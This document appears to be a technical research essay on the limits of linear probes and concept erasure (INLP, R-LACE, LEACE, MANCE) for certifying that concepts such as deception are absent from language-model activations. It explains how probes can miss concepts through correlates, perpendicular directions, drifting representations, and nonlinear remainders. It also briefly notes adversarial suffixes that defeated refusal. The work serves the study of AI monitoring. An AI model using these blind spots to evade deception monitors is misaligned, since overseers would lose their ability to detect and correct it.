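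One probe may not be enough for a concept as broad as deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception could improve it by 0.108. They recommend matching probes to specific threats. That is sensible for monitoring, but arguing that deception is absent would then require a probe for every type, including types nobody has listed.

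Whitening requires no knowledge of the correlate. It removes correlations between directions in the activations and gives every direction the same variance, so a correlate no longer gets extra weight just because its values are large. Holstege and colleagues simulated a concept feature near ±1 and a correlate near ±5 that agreed with it in 90% of training examples. Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy on new data where the two were unrelated, provided there were fewer noise coordinates than training examples.

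They also prove a formula for the weights that whitening produces in very large samples with more noise coordinates than examples. With the simulation's values, the formula gives a change in the score of about ±0.97 from the concept and ±0.02 from the correlate. If the noise in each feature is as large as its signal, the figures become ±0.40 and ±0.24. As the correlation in the training data approaches 100%, the two effects become equal. In the two-number example, whitening changes nothing, because the training activations all lie on one line and contain no information to separate the concept from the violent word.

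### What successful transfer shows about a region

Some probes transfer well. Jayabahu cites a deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that was trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on new kinds of strategic deception. Probes may therefore sometimes read the intended concept. Even a probe that reads a correlate can be complete if every input with the concept also has the correlate. Good results on tests across varied formats and instructions therefore make completeness more plausible for regions that resemble the tests.

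Transfer tests can't reveal a correlate that all the tests share. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, and probes trained on the other subjects transferred as well. But each subject had only 12 facts and the lies followed a common template, so, as the paper acknowledges, the probe may have learned the template. This result gives little reason to expect high scores for a region of lies written in some other way.

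Passing tests for known correlates does not rule out unknown ones either. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues designed for specific correlates, including compliance. But it scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character instruction. They conclude that other correlates probably remain to be found.

Devbunova's improved probe may also have a gap. It classified none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations, although both collections exist to test models. These are misses if the label means that a prompt came from a test, but they may not be if it means that a prompt looks like one, because a bare harmful request may look no different from one that a real user would send.

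## Can the concept lie in a direction the probe does not read?

Even if a linear probe reads the concept and not a correlate, it responds to only one direction in activation space. If an input adds a vector v to the activation, the score changes by

w·v = |w|·|v|·cos θ,

where |w| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors and θ is the angle between them. When v is perpendicular to w, the score stays the same however long v is. A proved bound therefore limits how far activations can move along w and leaves every perpendicular direction free.

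In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to any given probe. Take a probe of length 1 on activations with 4,096 coordinates, the size in Llama-3.1-8B. The squared cosines between a random direction and 4,096 mutually perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the squared cosine with any one axis averages 1/4,096. The cosine itself has a nearly normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/64, and its average absolute value is

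√(2/π)/64 ≈ 0.0125.

If a concept adds a component of length 10 in a random direction, the probe's score moves by about 0.12 on average, compared with 10 if the component lies along w. Fewer than one random direction in a billion would move the score by 1 or more.

A fitted probe's direction is not random with respect to its concept, so the calculation matters mainly for whatever the training data left out, such as another form of the concept or the same concept in a different setting. If what was left out has its own direction, the probe may barely respond to it.

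### Removing directions one at a time

To look for other directions, researchers can delete the probe's direction from the activations and fit a new probe to what remains. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Fit a linear probe w to the activations.
2. Replace every activation h with h − (w·h)/(w·w)·w, which removes the part of h that lies along w.
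3. Repeat with the edited activations until no linear probe does better than always guessing the more common label.

Each new probe is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After step 2, the first probe gives every input the same score, its offset b, even if the next probe reads the concept well.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of word vectors, using labels for whether each word is associated more with men or women. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions carry gender.

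*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduces R-LACE, a later method that needs to remove far fewer directions than INLP. For a fixed number of directions, R-LACE looks for the projection that leaves the best remaining linear predictor with the highest error. On BERT's activations for short biographies, linear probes identified the subject's gender with 99.3% accuracy. Removing one direction with R-LACE cut this to 52.5%, no better than always guessing the more common gender, while removing one with INLP left it at 99.0%. INLP needed about 100 removals to match R-LACE, and by then it had also cut accuracy at predicting the person's profession from 79.1% to 71.9%.

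*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods on a concept closer to safety, whether an answer is correct. Language models processed correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes (0.5 is chance).

| Model | Before removal | After 32 INLP removals | After R-LACE |
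|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

### Why the two methods disagree

A small example shows that we can't infer from the INLP column that the larger models store correctness in more than 32 directions, or from the R-LACE column that they store it in only one.

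Suppose a layer produces two numbers, (n + c, n), where c is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and n is noise that is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whether or not the concept is present. The possible activations are (2, 1) and (0, −1) with the concept, and (0, 1) and (−2, −1) without it. The concept affects only the first number, but the best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the noise.

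INLP deletes the direction (1, −1). The part that remains depends on the sum of the two numbers, which is 3 or −1 with the concept and 1 or −3 without it. A new probe on this sum can still classify three of the four cases correctly, so INLP deletes that direction too, which leaves nothing. Deleting the first number would have been enough, since the second is noise.

INLP deletes the direction that is best for reading the concept, which can differ from the direction in which the concept moves activations. As a result, INLP can count two directions for a concept that moves activations along only one. For linear regression, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* proves that the best direction for reading the concept generally differs from the direction in which the concept moves activations, and that deleting the latter is optimal.

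R-LACE's success does not show how many directions the model uses for a concept either. For a concept that is either present or absent, deleting the difference between the two class means always makes the means equal, which by the *LEACE* theorem is enough to defeat every linear probe. This works however many directions the model uses, so, as Cho and colleagues point out, successfully removing one direction cannot distinguish a concept with one dimension from a concept with eight. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on class means hid gender in the GloVe vectors from *Null It Out*'s experiment about as well as the 35 rounds of INLP.

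The number of INLP rounds also depends on things other than the concept. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the first round deletes a feature the model needs for its main task and leaves the concept's feature untouched. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), at most three rounds were enough to hide the intermediate entity in a reasoning problem. But a classifier with many possible answers has many weight vectors, and one round can delete all of their directions. The number of dimensions in the activation probably matters too, since 32 directions are 4% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions but less than 1% of Mistral-7B's 4,096.

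The INLP results show that probes perpendicular to the original one can still read correctness. This alone doesn't make the original probe incomplete, because if every wrong answer moves the activation along several directions at once, a probe on any one of them can detect every wrong answer. A probe is incomplete when only some of the inputs with the concept move the activation along its direction.

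Cho and colleagues found such a case when they trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on HaluEval, which has a different format and includes a passage with each question. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.47, while a new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The absolute cosine between the old and new directions was 0.08, so a component of length 10 along the new direction would change a unit-length old probe's score by only 0.8. But perpendicular directions alone would leave the old probes' AUROC near 0.5. Values far below that suggest that the old probes also read something that accompanies correct answers in one dataset and wrong answers in the other.

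### A direction that reverses every turn

A network trained on the board game Othello is a cleaner example, because the labels are beyond dispute. Players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on lists of legal moves without giving it the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

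Li and colleagues then fitted probes to determine whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes made errors on at least 20% of squares, which was not much better than they did on an untrained network. Using small neural networks as probes reduced the error rate to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network they were probing represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

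Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. On the same network, linear probes for the new labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white. The network had a direction for each square, but the colour it indicated switched every turn. "Mine" means black on odd turns and white on even turns, so no fixed direction corresponds to "black" throughout a game.

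A probe for "black" trained only on odd turns would work almost perfectly on other odd turns, because it would learn the direction for "mine". On even turns, it would give high scores to white discs and low scores to black ones. A proved bound on its output over a set of even turns would then be evidence that the square isn't white, but the square could be black in every one of them.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

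Refusal was the standard example of a concept with a single direction. Arditi and colleagues (2024) subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, and found evidence that this one direction determines whether a model refuses. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for other directions that make a model refuse harmless requests when added to its activations and answer harmful requests when removed from them.

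In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. A five-dimensional cone contains every sum λ₁b₁ + … + λ₅b₅, where the b's are fixed perpendicular unit vectors and no λ is negative. The effect weakened as they added dimensions, and it was much weaker for the lower-performing directions in the larger cones.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, a perpendicular one also weakened in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore searched for directions that stay equally strong when the others are removed, and found several of those too. Text can affect at least one of them, since adversarial suffixes optimised partly to suppress it got past the model's refusal 36% of the time. That test did not establish whether text can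 suppress one direction and leave the others intact, which would be necessary to separate them with real inputs.

A probe along b₁ does not respond to movement along b₂. But a single probe can respond to movement along every direction in a cone if it points through the middle. With w = (b₁ + … + b₅)/√5, movement of length 1 along any of the five directions raises the score by 1/√5, or about 0.45. Movements along several of them can't cancel, because no λ is negative. A linear probe may therefore still detect a five-dimensional concept, if it is trained on examples of all five dimensions.

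A probe that reads a single direction cannot fully capture a concept represented as a circle, which spans two dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. The paper calls a feature multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift of the axes can split it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. If the days are evenly spaced and a probe points from the centre towards Monday, the days score as follows, in units of the circle's radius:

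| Day | Score |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

Suppose the concept is "the text names a day" and text that names no day sits at the centre, with a score of 0. The probe then gives four of the seven days lower scores than text that names no day. Rotating the probe changes which days it misses, but the seven scores always add up to zero, so some are always negative. A real layer might also have a separate direction that all seven days share, which a probe could use instead.

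A probe confined to the plane of the weekday circle would also read almost nothing about the time of day. Engels and colleagues had reported that times of day shift a weekday towards its neighbours, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured this shift in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 hours. The hour moved a day by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. Of the variation between hours, 99.8% lay outside the plane, along an axis at 88° to it.

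### Directions that change over a conversation

A claim's representation can cross a probe's decision boundary even when the model and the probe don't change. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify factual answers from Gemma 3 27B's activations as it processed "Yes" or "No" after a question. The first probe's classifications reversed as soon as a short prompt told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything wrongly. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to identify factual answers whether or not the model was answering truthfully.

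They then replayed scripted conversations and tested the improved probe after each turn. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Throughout both, factual answers to basic science questions kept scoring higher than false ones, but on questions about the conversation's topic, false answers came to score higher overall. This reversal appeared in every layer where the probe worked, from about a third of the way through the model onwards, so reading a different layer would not have avoided it.

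Several variations suggest that the role the model plays matters more than the topic. When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the scores shifted back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model had much less effect than the conversation. The reversal was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4B version.

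Gemma's answers changed along with the scores. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0% after the chakra conversation, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. One could therefore argue that the direction always represented what the model treats as true in its current role, which is a correlate of factuality. Whether or not the direction's meaning changed, a low score from a probe for false claims, made by reversing the sign of this one, would not show that a claim about chakras is true.

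### Layers, token positions and further training

Moving a probe to another layer of the same model can also change what it reads. Cho and colleagues compared the weights of their correctness probes across layers and found distinct early, middle and late groups. The average similarity was 0.81 within a group and much lower between groups. The concept also becomes easier to read by the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC rose from 0.59 at the first layer to 0.92 halfway through, then fell to 0.87 at the last.

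*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests harmfulness probes on models after they have trained on harmless data, which can weaken their refusals. At a token in the user's request, the original probe separated harmful from harmless prompts as well as it had before this training. At the last token of the chat template, just before the model's reply, it kept only 38% of its original separation (the gap between the two average scores, relative to their spread) in models whose refusals had weakened. A new linear probe at that position recovered 67%. Part of the loss therefore came from a change of direction, and part from a weakening that no new linear probe could repair.

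Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without any change to the model's weights. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that probes trained under an initial prompt had F1 scores (a measure that combines misses and false alarms) of 0.77 to 0.83. After training had adapted the prompt, the same probes scored 0.16 to 0.73, while new probes scored 0.74 to 0.80. Padding the prompt to the same length lowered the scores similarly, so much of the shift may be unrelated to the adapted prompt's content.

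Continued training can make an old probe useless even if the information survives. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map plus a constant shift, fitted to pairs of old and new activations without concept labels, restored them in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training pressure can also move a concept away from a fixed probe. If a verifier proved the bound on an old probe's score again for the updated network, the bound would hold, but the probe might no longer read the concept.

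### Evidence for one stable direction

Some concepts keep the same direction across considerable changes. The "mine" direction works throughout an Othello game, the harmfulness direction read at the request survived benign fine-tuning, and Lampinen and colleagues' probe kept classifying factual answers to general questions correctly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) finds that linear probes for harmful requests still work after distillation, in which a model trains on another model's outputs.

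Correctness also appears to occupy fewer dimensions in other tests than the INLP results suggest. Cho and colleagues restricted their probes to the few directions most closely related to the labels. The probes did best with two to eight directions in all eleven models, but a single direction always came within 0.07 of the best AUROC. They also swapped part of one activation into another and concluded that the causal effect occupies at most five dimensions. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the swaps only had to flip a classifier's prediction from saved activations, not the model's own output. One direction did almost as well as five in this test.

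A shared direction can exist even when training on one dataset fails to find it. In the five instruction-tuned models tested, Cho and colleagues' probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets and testing on a held-out one raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91. These averages exclude HaluEval, the dataset whose direction was almost perpendicular.

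Successful transfer usually means that the old probe still ranks inputs well, but a proof about a threshold requires more than good ranking. Suppose the probe's scores with and without the concept are normally distributed, with means six standard deviations apart and the threshold halfway between them. If further training rotates the concept's direction by 60° and changes nothing else, the means of the old probe's scores will be only three standard deviations apart, because cos 60° = 0.5. AUROC falls only from nearly 1 to 0.98, but the miss rate rises from 0.1% to 6.7%.

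A shift can do the same without any rotation. Gupta and colleagues found that different contexts move all seven weekdays together and leave their arrangement unchanged. If a context lowers every score by the same amount, the probe still ranks inputs within that context perfectly, but every input with the concept could fall below the old threshold.

Even with no rotation or shift, one direction may not separate the classes completely. Cho and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers form two similar clusters, offset from each other. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95, which their probe reached on Qwen2.5-14B, puts the averages 2.3 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them would miss 12% of wrong answers. Missing only 1% would require lowering the threshold to the average score of correct answers. Half of the correct answers would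 then score above the threshold, so no verifier could prove that their scores stay below it.

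## What remains when no linear probe can find the concept?

Each failure so far involved one probe, or a few directions at a time. Linear guardedness covers linear predictors in every direction. The *LEACE* theorem, that it holds exactly when the mean activation is the same with and without the concept, has a short proof. (If the concept has more than two classes, they must all share one mean.)

### Why equal means defeat every linear predictor

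The theorem covers every loss that is convex in the score, meaning the loss at an average of scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Log loss and squared error are convex, but accuracy is not. Here, μ₁ is the mean activation of inputs with the concept, μ₀ is the mean activation of those without it, and π is the share of inputs that have it.

Suppose first that h has the same mean μ on inputs with the concept and inputs without it, and take any score s = w·h + b. The score is linear, so its average on each class is w·μ + b. The loss is convex, so the average loss on each class is at least the loss at that average score. Giving every input the score w·μ + b would therefore do at least as well as the probe on both classes.

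Now suppose the means differ. The best constant guess gives every input the probability π. At that guess, the gradient of the log loss with respect to w is

π(1 − π)(μ₀ − μ₁),

which is not zero. A small step in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ therefore lowers the loss, so some linear probe beats the constant guess.

Linear guardedness is a far stronger condition than a bound on one probe's output. The bound is a single inequality, whereas for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 numbers per activation, linear guardedness is 4,096 equations, one for the average of each number. These equations also constrain every direction perpendicular to the probe's, and lowering an offset cannot satisfy them.

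The bound is stronger than equal means in one respect, because it holds for every input in its region, while equal means constrain only averages. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for every input without the concept. For inputs with the concept, it is 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −99 in the remaining case. Both means are 0, so logistic regression on this coordinate can only make a constant guess. But a probe that reports the concept whenever the coordinate exceeds 0.5 misses only 1% of cases and raises no false alarms. The example is contrived, but He and colleagues make the same general point about AUROC, that a linear score can still rank inputs with the concept above those without it when the means are equal.

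### How LEACE makes the means equal

When the means differ, LEACE edits the activations with the formula

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the overall mean activation, and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part of the whitened activation that lies along directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The method subtracts μ from the activation, applies W, P and W⁺ in that order, and subtracts the result from the original activation.

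For a concept that is either present or absent, let δ = μ₁ − μ₀, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The fraction is the score of a linear probe with weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, the best direction for reading the concept under squared error. The formula multiplies that score by δ, the direction in which the concept moves activations.

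In the earlier example with activations (n + c, n), where c marks the concept and n is noise, the concept changes only the first number, but the best probe uses the difference between the two. LEACE therefore subtracts c from the first number, which leaves (n, n). Deleting the first number would also equalise the means, but it would change the activations twice as much, measured by mean squared distance. *LEACE* proves that no other linear map, with or without a constant shift, can achieve guardedness with a smaller change. In this example, no decoder can recover anything about the concept afterwards, because c affected only the mean.

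An edit that shrinks activations along some directions, without deleting any, could bring an old probe's scores below its threshold, but a new probe can compensate with larger weights. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) studied such a filter in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*. Across three language models and seven traits, including sycophancy and humour, new linear probes averaged 89.3% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) both before and after the filter.

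In the same tests, LEACE reduced the accuracy of new linear probes to 66.3%, not 50%. Its guarantee covers the examples used to estimate its means and covariances, and here each eraser had only 120 examples, far fewer than the number of coordinates in an activation. According to He and colleagues, the squared difference in means that remains on new data grows with the number of coordinates divided by the number of examples. When they fitted LEACE to many more examples, from a collection of face photographs, linear probes reached an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on those images and only 0.538 to 0.554 on new ones.

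### Four points that no straight line separates

Even when a concept is exactly guarded, a slightly more flexible decoder can recover it. In the earlier sign example, the four activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equally likely. If the concept is now "the signs differ", the class means still coincide, so LEACE returns the activations unchanged.

Bounding the output of every linear probe does not certify that a concept is absent either. If a probe has weights of length 1 and no offset, its score cannot exceed the length of the activation, which is √2, or about 1.414. Every such probe therefore stays below a threshold of 1.42 on every input, even though half the inputs have the concept. This proof uses only the length of the activations, so it would work equally well for any other concept.

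A layer with two ReLU units recovers the concept exactly:

| Activation (h₁, h₂) | Signs differ? | ReLU(h₁ − h₂) | ReLU(h₂ − h₁) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | yes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | yes | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A linear probe on the two new units can add them and subtract 1, which gives a score of 1 when the signs differ and −1 when they agree. If those units belong to the network's next layer, logistic regression can read the concept perfectly there even though it could not at the layer before. Guardedness therefore has to be checked, or enforced, at each layer separately. *LEACE* describes a procedure for enforcing it called concept scrubbing, which works through the layers in order and fits each eraser to activations that the earlier edits have already changed.

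### What a small network reads after LEACE

Language models also retain information about a concept when no linear probe can find it. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested 13 models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They took activations from each model's middle layer and tried to erase three concepts: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the gender of a biography's subject, and whether a response is safe. For each of the 39 model-concept pairs, they used 7,200 examples for fitting and 2,400 for testing. After each edit, they trained a new probe, a small neural network with 128 hidden units, and measured its accuracy on the test examples.

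The table averages the results over the 13 models. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

| Concept | Majority baseline | After LEACE | LEACE plus covariance step | Full MANCE method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

After LEACE, the new probe was still 18.6 points above the baseline on average, and it fell to the baseline in only five of the 39 combinations. A failure of LEACE to generalise is unlikely to explain most of this gap. The probe trained on the same examples as LEACE, where no linear signal was left, so what it learned there must have been nonlinear. He and colleagues found an even clearer contrast in four image models. On new face photographs, linear probes reached an AUROC of at most 0.554, while small neural networks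 averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

Avitan and colleagues describe sycophancy as an exception that linear methods had already solved. This is true in the sense that a linear edit was enough if it deleted the right directions, but defeating every linear probe was not always enough. LEACE alone brought the probe down to the baseline in all three Qwen models and in Gemma-3-4B. In Mistral-7B, however, the probe still identified sycophancy with 92.0% accuracy, against a baseline of 55.1%. An extra step removed nearly all of the remainder. It is also a linear projection, but it deletes directions in which the two classes differ in their covariance instead of their mean. INLP, which deletes many directions, also brought Mistral-7B to within 0.3 points of the baseline.

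In the four-point example, both classes have the same mean, but the two numbers have positive covariance in the class where their signs agree and negative covariance in the class where they differ. The covariance step deletes the directions along which the classes' covariance matrices differ most, which are (1, 1) and (1, −1). This leaves nothing in a two-dimensional example, but the loss can be small in an activation with thousands of dimensions.

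### Erasers built against nonlinear probes

The full MANCE method applies LEACE and the covariance step, then up to 60 rounds of edits. Each round finds the direction in which a nonlinear probe is most sensitive at a given activation and shrinks the activation's component along it. The edit stays within directions in which nearby real activations vary, which makes it less likely to damage other information. Every eight rounds, a newly trained probe replaces the old one to detect what the earlier edits missed.

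The researchers allowed the edits to lower accuracy by at most 3 points on a second concept that they wanted to keep. The method stayed within this limit in 37 combinations, and the new probe's average accuracy across them matched the baseline. Without restrictions on the direction of its edits, the method stayed within the limit in only 30 combinations and left the new probe's accuracy 9.8 points above the baseline.

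As Avitan and colleagues acknowledge, these results come from one type of probe, and another type might still find the concept. The results may also look better than they are, for two reasons. For each combination, the reported edit is the one whose probe did worst on the test examples, which biases the reported accuracy downward. And in most of the successful cases, the probe's accuracy matched the baseline to the last reported digit, as it would if the probe gave every example the same answer. That could happen either because no information is left or because the probe, limited to 200 training steps, stopped before finding any.

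Another approach tries to make the entire distribution of activations the same with and without the concept. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, train a projection for this purpose, using a similarity that falls with the distance between two activations:

k(h, h′) = exp(−|h − h′|²/(2σ²)).

The squared distance between the two classes' distributions is the average similarity of pairs within the first class, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average for pairs from different classes. It is zero only if the distributions are identical.

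This distance can be above zero even when the class means are equal. In the four-point example with σ = 2, two activations from the same class have an average similarity of 0.684, and two from different classes have 0.607. The squared distance is 2·0.684 − 2·0.607, or about 0.155. If training brought the distance between the true distributions to exactly zero, no decoder could recover the concept. But training only reduces an estimate of the distance from a sample, and that estimate may not reach zero. Training may not even equalise the means, so one version of the method applies LEACE first. Saillenfest and Lemberger call nonlinear erasure largely an open problem.

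*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) adds a way to check that an eraser keeps everything else. An encoder turns the activation into an edited vector, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that vector and the concept's label. The paper proves that if the rebuilding is perfect and the edited vector is independent of the concept, the edited vector keeps as much information about the activation as any vector independent of the concept can.

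The first half of that conclusion restates the assumption of independence, so the theorem gives little help in showing that a trained encoder has erased anything. The theorem also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, but gender and profession are not independent in real biographies. Simai and colleagues acknowledge both limits and find in simulations that small departures from the second assumption do little harm. In practice, their method preserved more useful information than competing methods. On BERT's activations for biographies, a new probe identified gender about 56% of the time, close to chance, while profession could still be predictable with about 74% accuracy. With Obliviator, the best competing method at that level of erasure, profession accuracy was 61%. On a small Llama model, gender accuracy was still about 63% in the result they highlight.

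A general guarantee may not be achievable. *LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no efficient method can hide a concept from every nonlinear decoder while leaving the rest of the activation intact. In the worst case, the activation encodes the concept cryptographically, and finding the concept to remove it would be as hard as breaking the cipher.

### A second fact can bring the concept back

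Erasure can also fail when the reader has information besides the activation, as happened when He and colleagues erased the concept of a chest tube from X-ray activations. Most patients with a tube had a collapsed lung and most without a tube did not, so that diagnosis was evidence of a tube.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose half of all patients have a tube, and the diagnosis applies to 80% of patients with a tube and 20% of those without. The activation has two numbers, the first being 1 if the diagnosis applies and the second being 1 if there is a tube, with 0 otherwise. LEACE sets the second number to 0.5 for everyone and changes the first as follows:

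| Patient | First number before | First number after |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, tube | 1 | 0.7 |
| Diagnosis, no tube | 1 | 1.3 |
| No diagnosis, tube | 0 | −0.3 |
| No diagnosis, no tube | 0 | 0.3 |

The averages with and without a tube are now both 0.5, as the theorem requires. The first number depended only on the diagnosis before the edit, but now it also depends on the tube. Patients with tubes have the diagnosis more often, and LEACE lowered their first number to cancel that effect. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore tell whether a patient has a tube by comparing the first number with a threshold, which is 1 for patients who have the diagnosis and 0 for those who don't.

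He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear signals. The covariance between the activation and the concept is the sum of a part from differences within each diagnosis and a part from differences between diagnoses. The second part is nonzero if tubes and diagnosis are associated and the mean activation still depends on the diagnosis. Linear guardedness makes the total covariance zero, so the first part must cancel the second, and a linear probe can detect tubes within at least one diagnosis.

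On the real X-rays, after LEACE, the attacker who saw only the activations predicted tubes with an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.886 when using the diagnosis alone. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker given both the activations and the diagnosis reached 0.771, down from 0.870 before the edit. He and colleagues then equalised the means within each diagnosis instead of overall. This preserved much more of the linear information about the diagnosis, but the attacker's AUROC barely changed, falling to 0.767, because the attack could use nonlinear signals.

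Even when an activation is fully statistically independent of a concept, combining it with another activation can reveal the concept. In the four-point example, the first number is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whether or not the signs differ, so no decoder can learn anything about the concept from that number alone. Someone who also knows the second number can tell whether the signs differ. Language models have a separate activation for every token, so two of them could each be independent of a concept that they determine together. A probe at either position would find nothing, but an attention head that reads both could recover the concept.

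### When a classifier's choice reveals an erased concept

A linear output layer can recover a linearly erased concept when it chooses among more than two classes. Each score has the same average with and without the concept, but choosing the highest score is not a linear operation. In the four-point example, a layer with the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) gives its highest score to the class whose weight vector matches the activation, so its choice identifies the point.

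Ravfogel and colleagues study log-linear guardedness, which is guardedness against logistic-regression and softmax classifiers. They prove that the concept can be predicted from a classifier's choice among more than two classes whenever a set of planes divides the activations into regions that each contain only one label. With two classes, the choice depends on whether a single linear score passes a threshold, so predicting the concept from the choice is the same as predicting it from that thresholded score. Their theorem for two classes therefore assumes that no such prediction works. Equal means do not ensure this, as the coordinate with rare values of −99 shows.

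They tested both cases on BERT's activations for biographies, after linearly erasing gender. Classifiers trained to tell two professions apart revealed little about gender. They then built classifiers meant to reveal gender as clearly as possible, and with four to eight classes, the classifiers' choices recovered almost all of the gender information. An output layer trained for an ordinary task might reveal much less.

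### Could the model's own later layers read the remainder?

If networks stored every concept linearly, the failure of all linear probes would be strong evidence that a concept was missing. *LEACE* suggests more cautiously that nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary, because interpretability researchers have had success describing networks as if they encode features in linear subspaces. Erasing linearly readable part-of-speech information from every layer also makes language models much worse at predicting text. And the Othello network seemed to store its board nonlinearly until researchers probed for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

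The information that Avitan and colleagues still found is compatible with this view. LEACE had edited the activations to make the class means equal, so the experiment does not show that the original networks stored the concepts nonlinearly. In the X-ray example, the remaining information was linear within each diagnosis and became nonlinear only when the two diagnoses were pooled. Something similar may happen with sycophancy, since Avitan and colleagues found large angles between the direction that best separates sycophantic from other activations overall and the directions that do so among similar activations. A broad concept may be a collection of narrower ones, each with its own direction. Even if this is right, the information is still in the activation, so the concept is not absent.

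Later layers are flexible enough to use the information that remains. Two ReLU units solve the four-point example, and the feed-forward part of a transformer layer is a small neural network, usually with thousands of units, compared with 128 in the probe that Avitan and colleagues used. But that probe learned from labelled examples of edited activations. The model's later layers learned from unedited activations, so they may respond to what remains after an edit only by accident.

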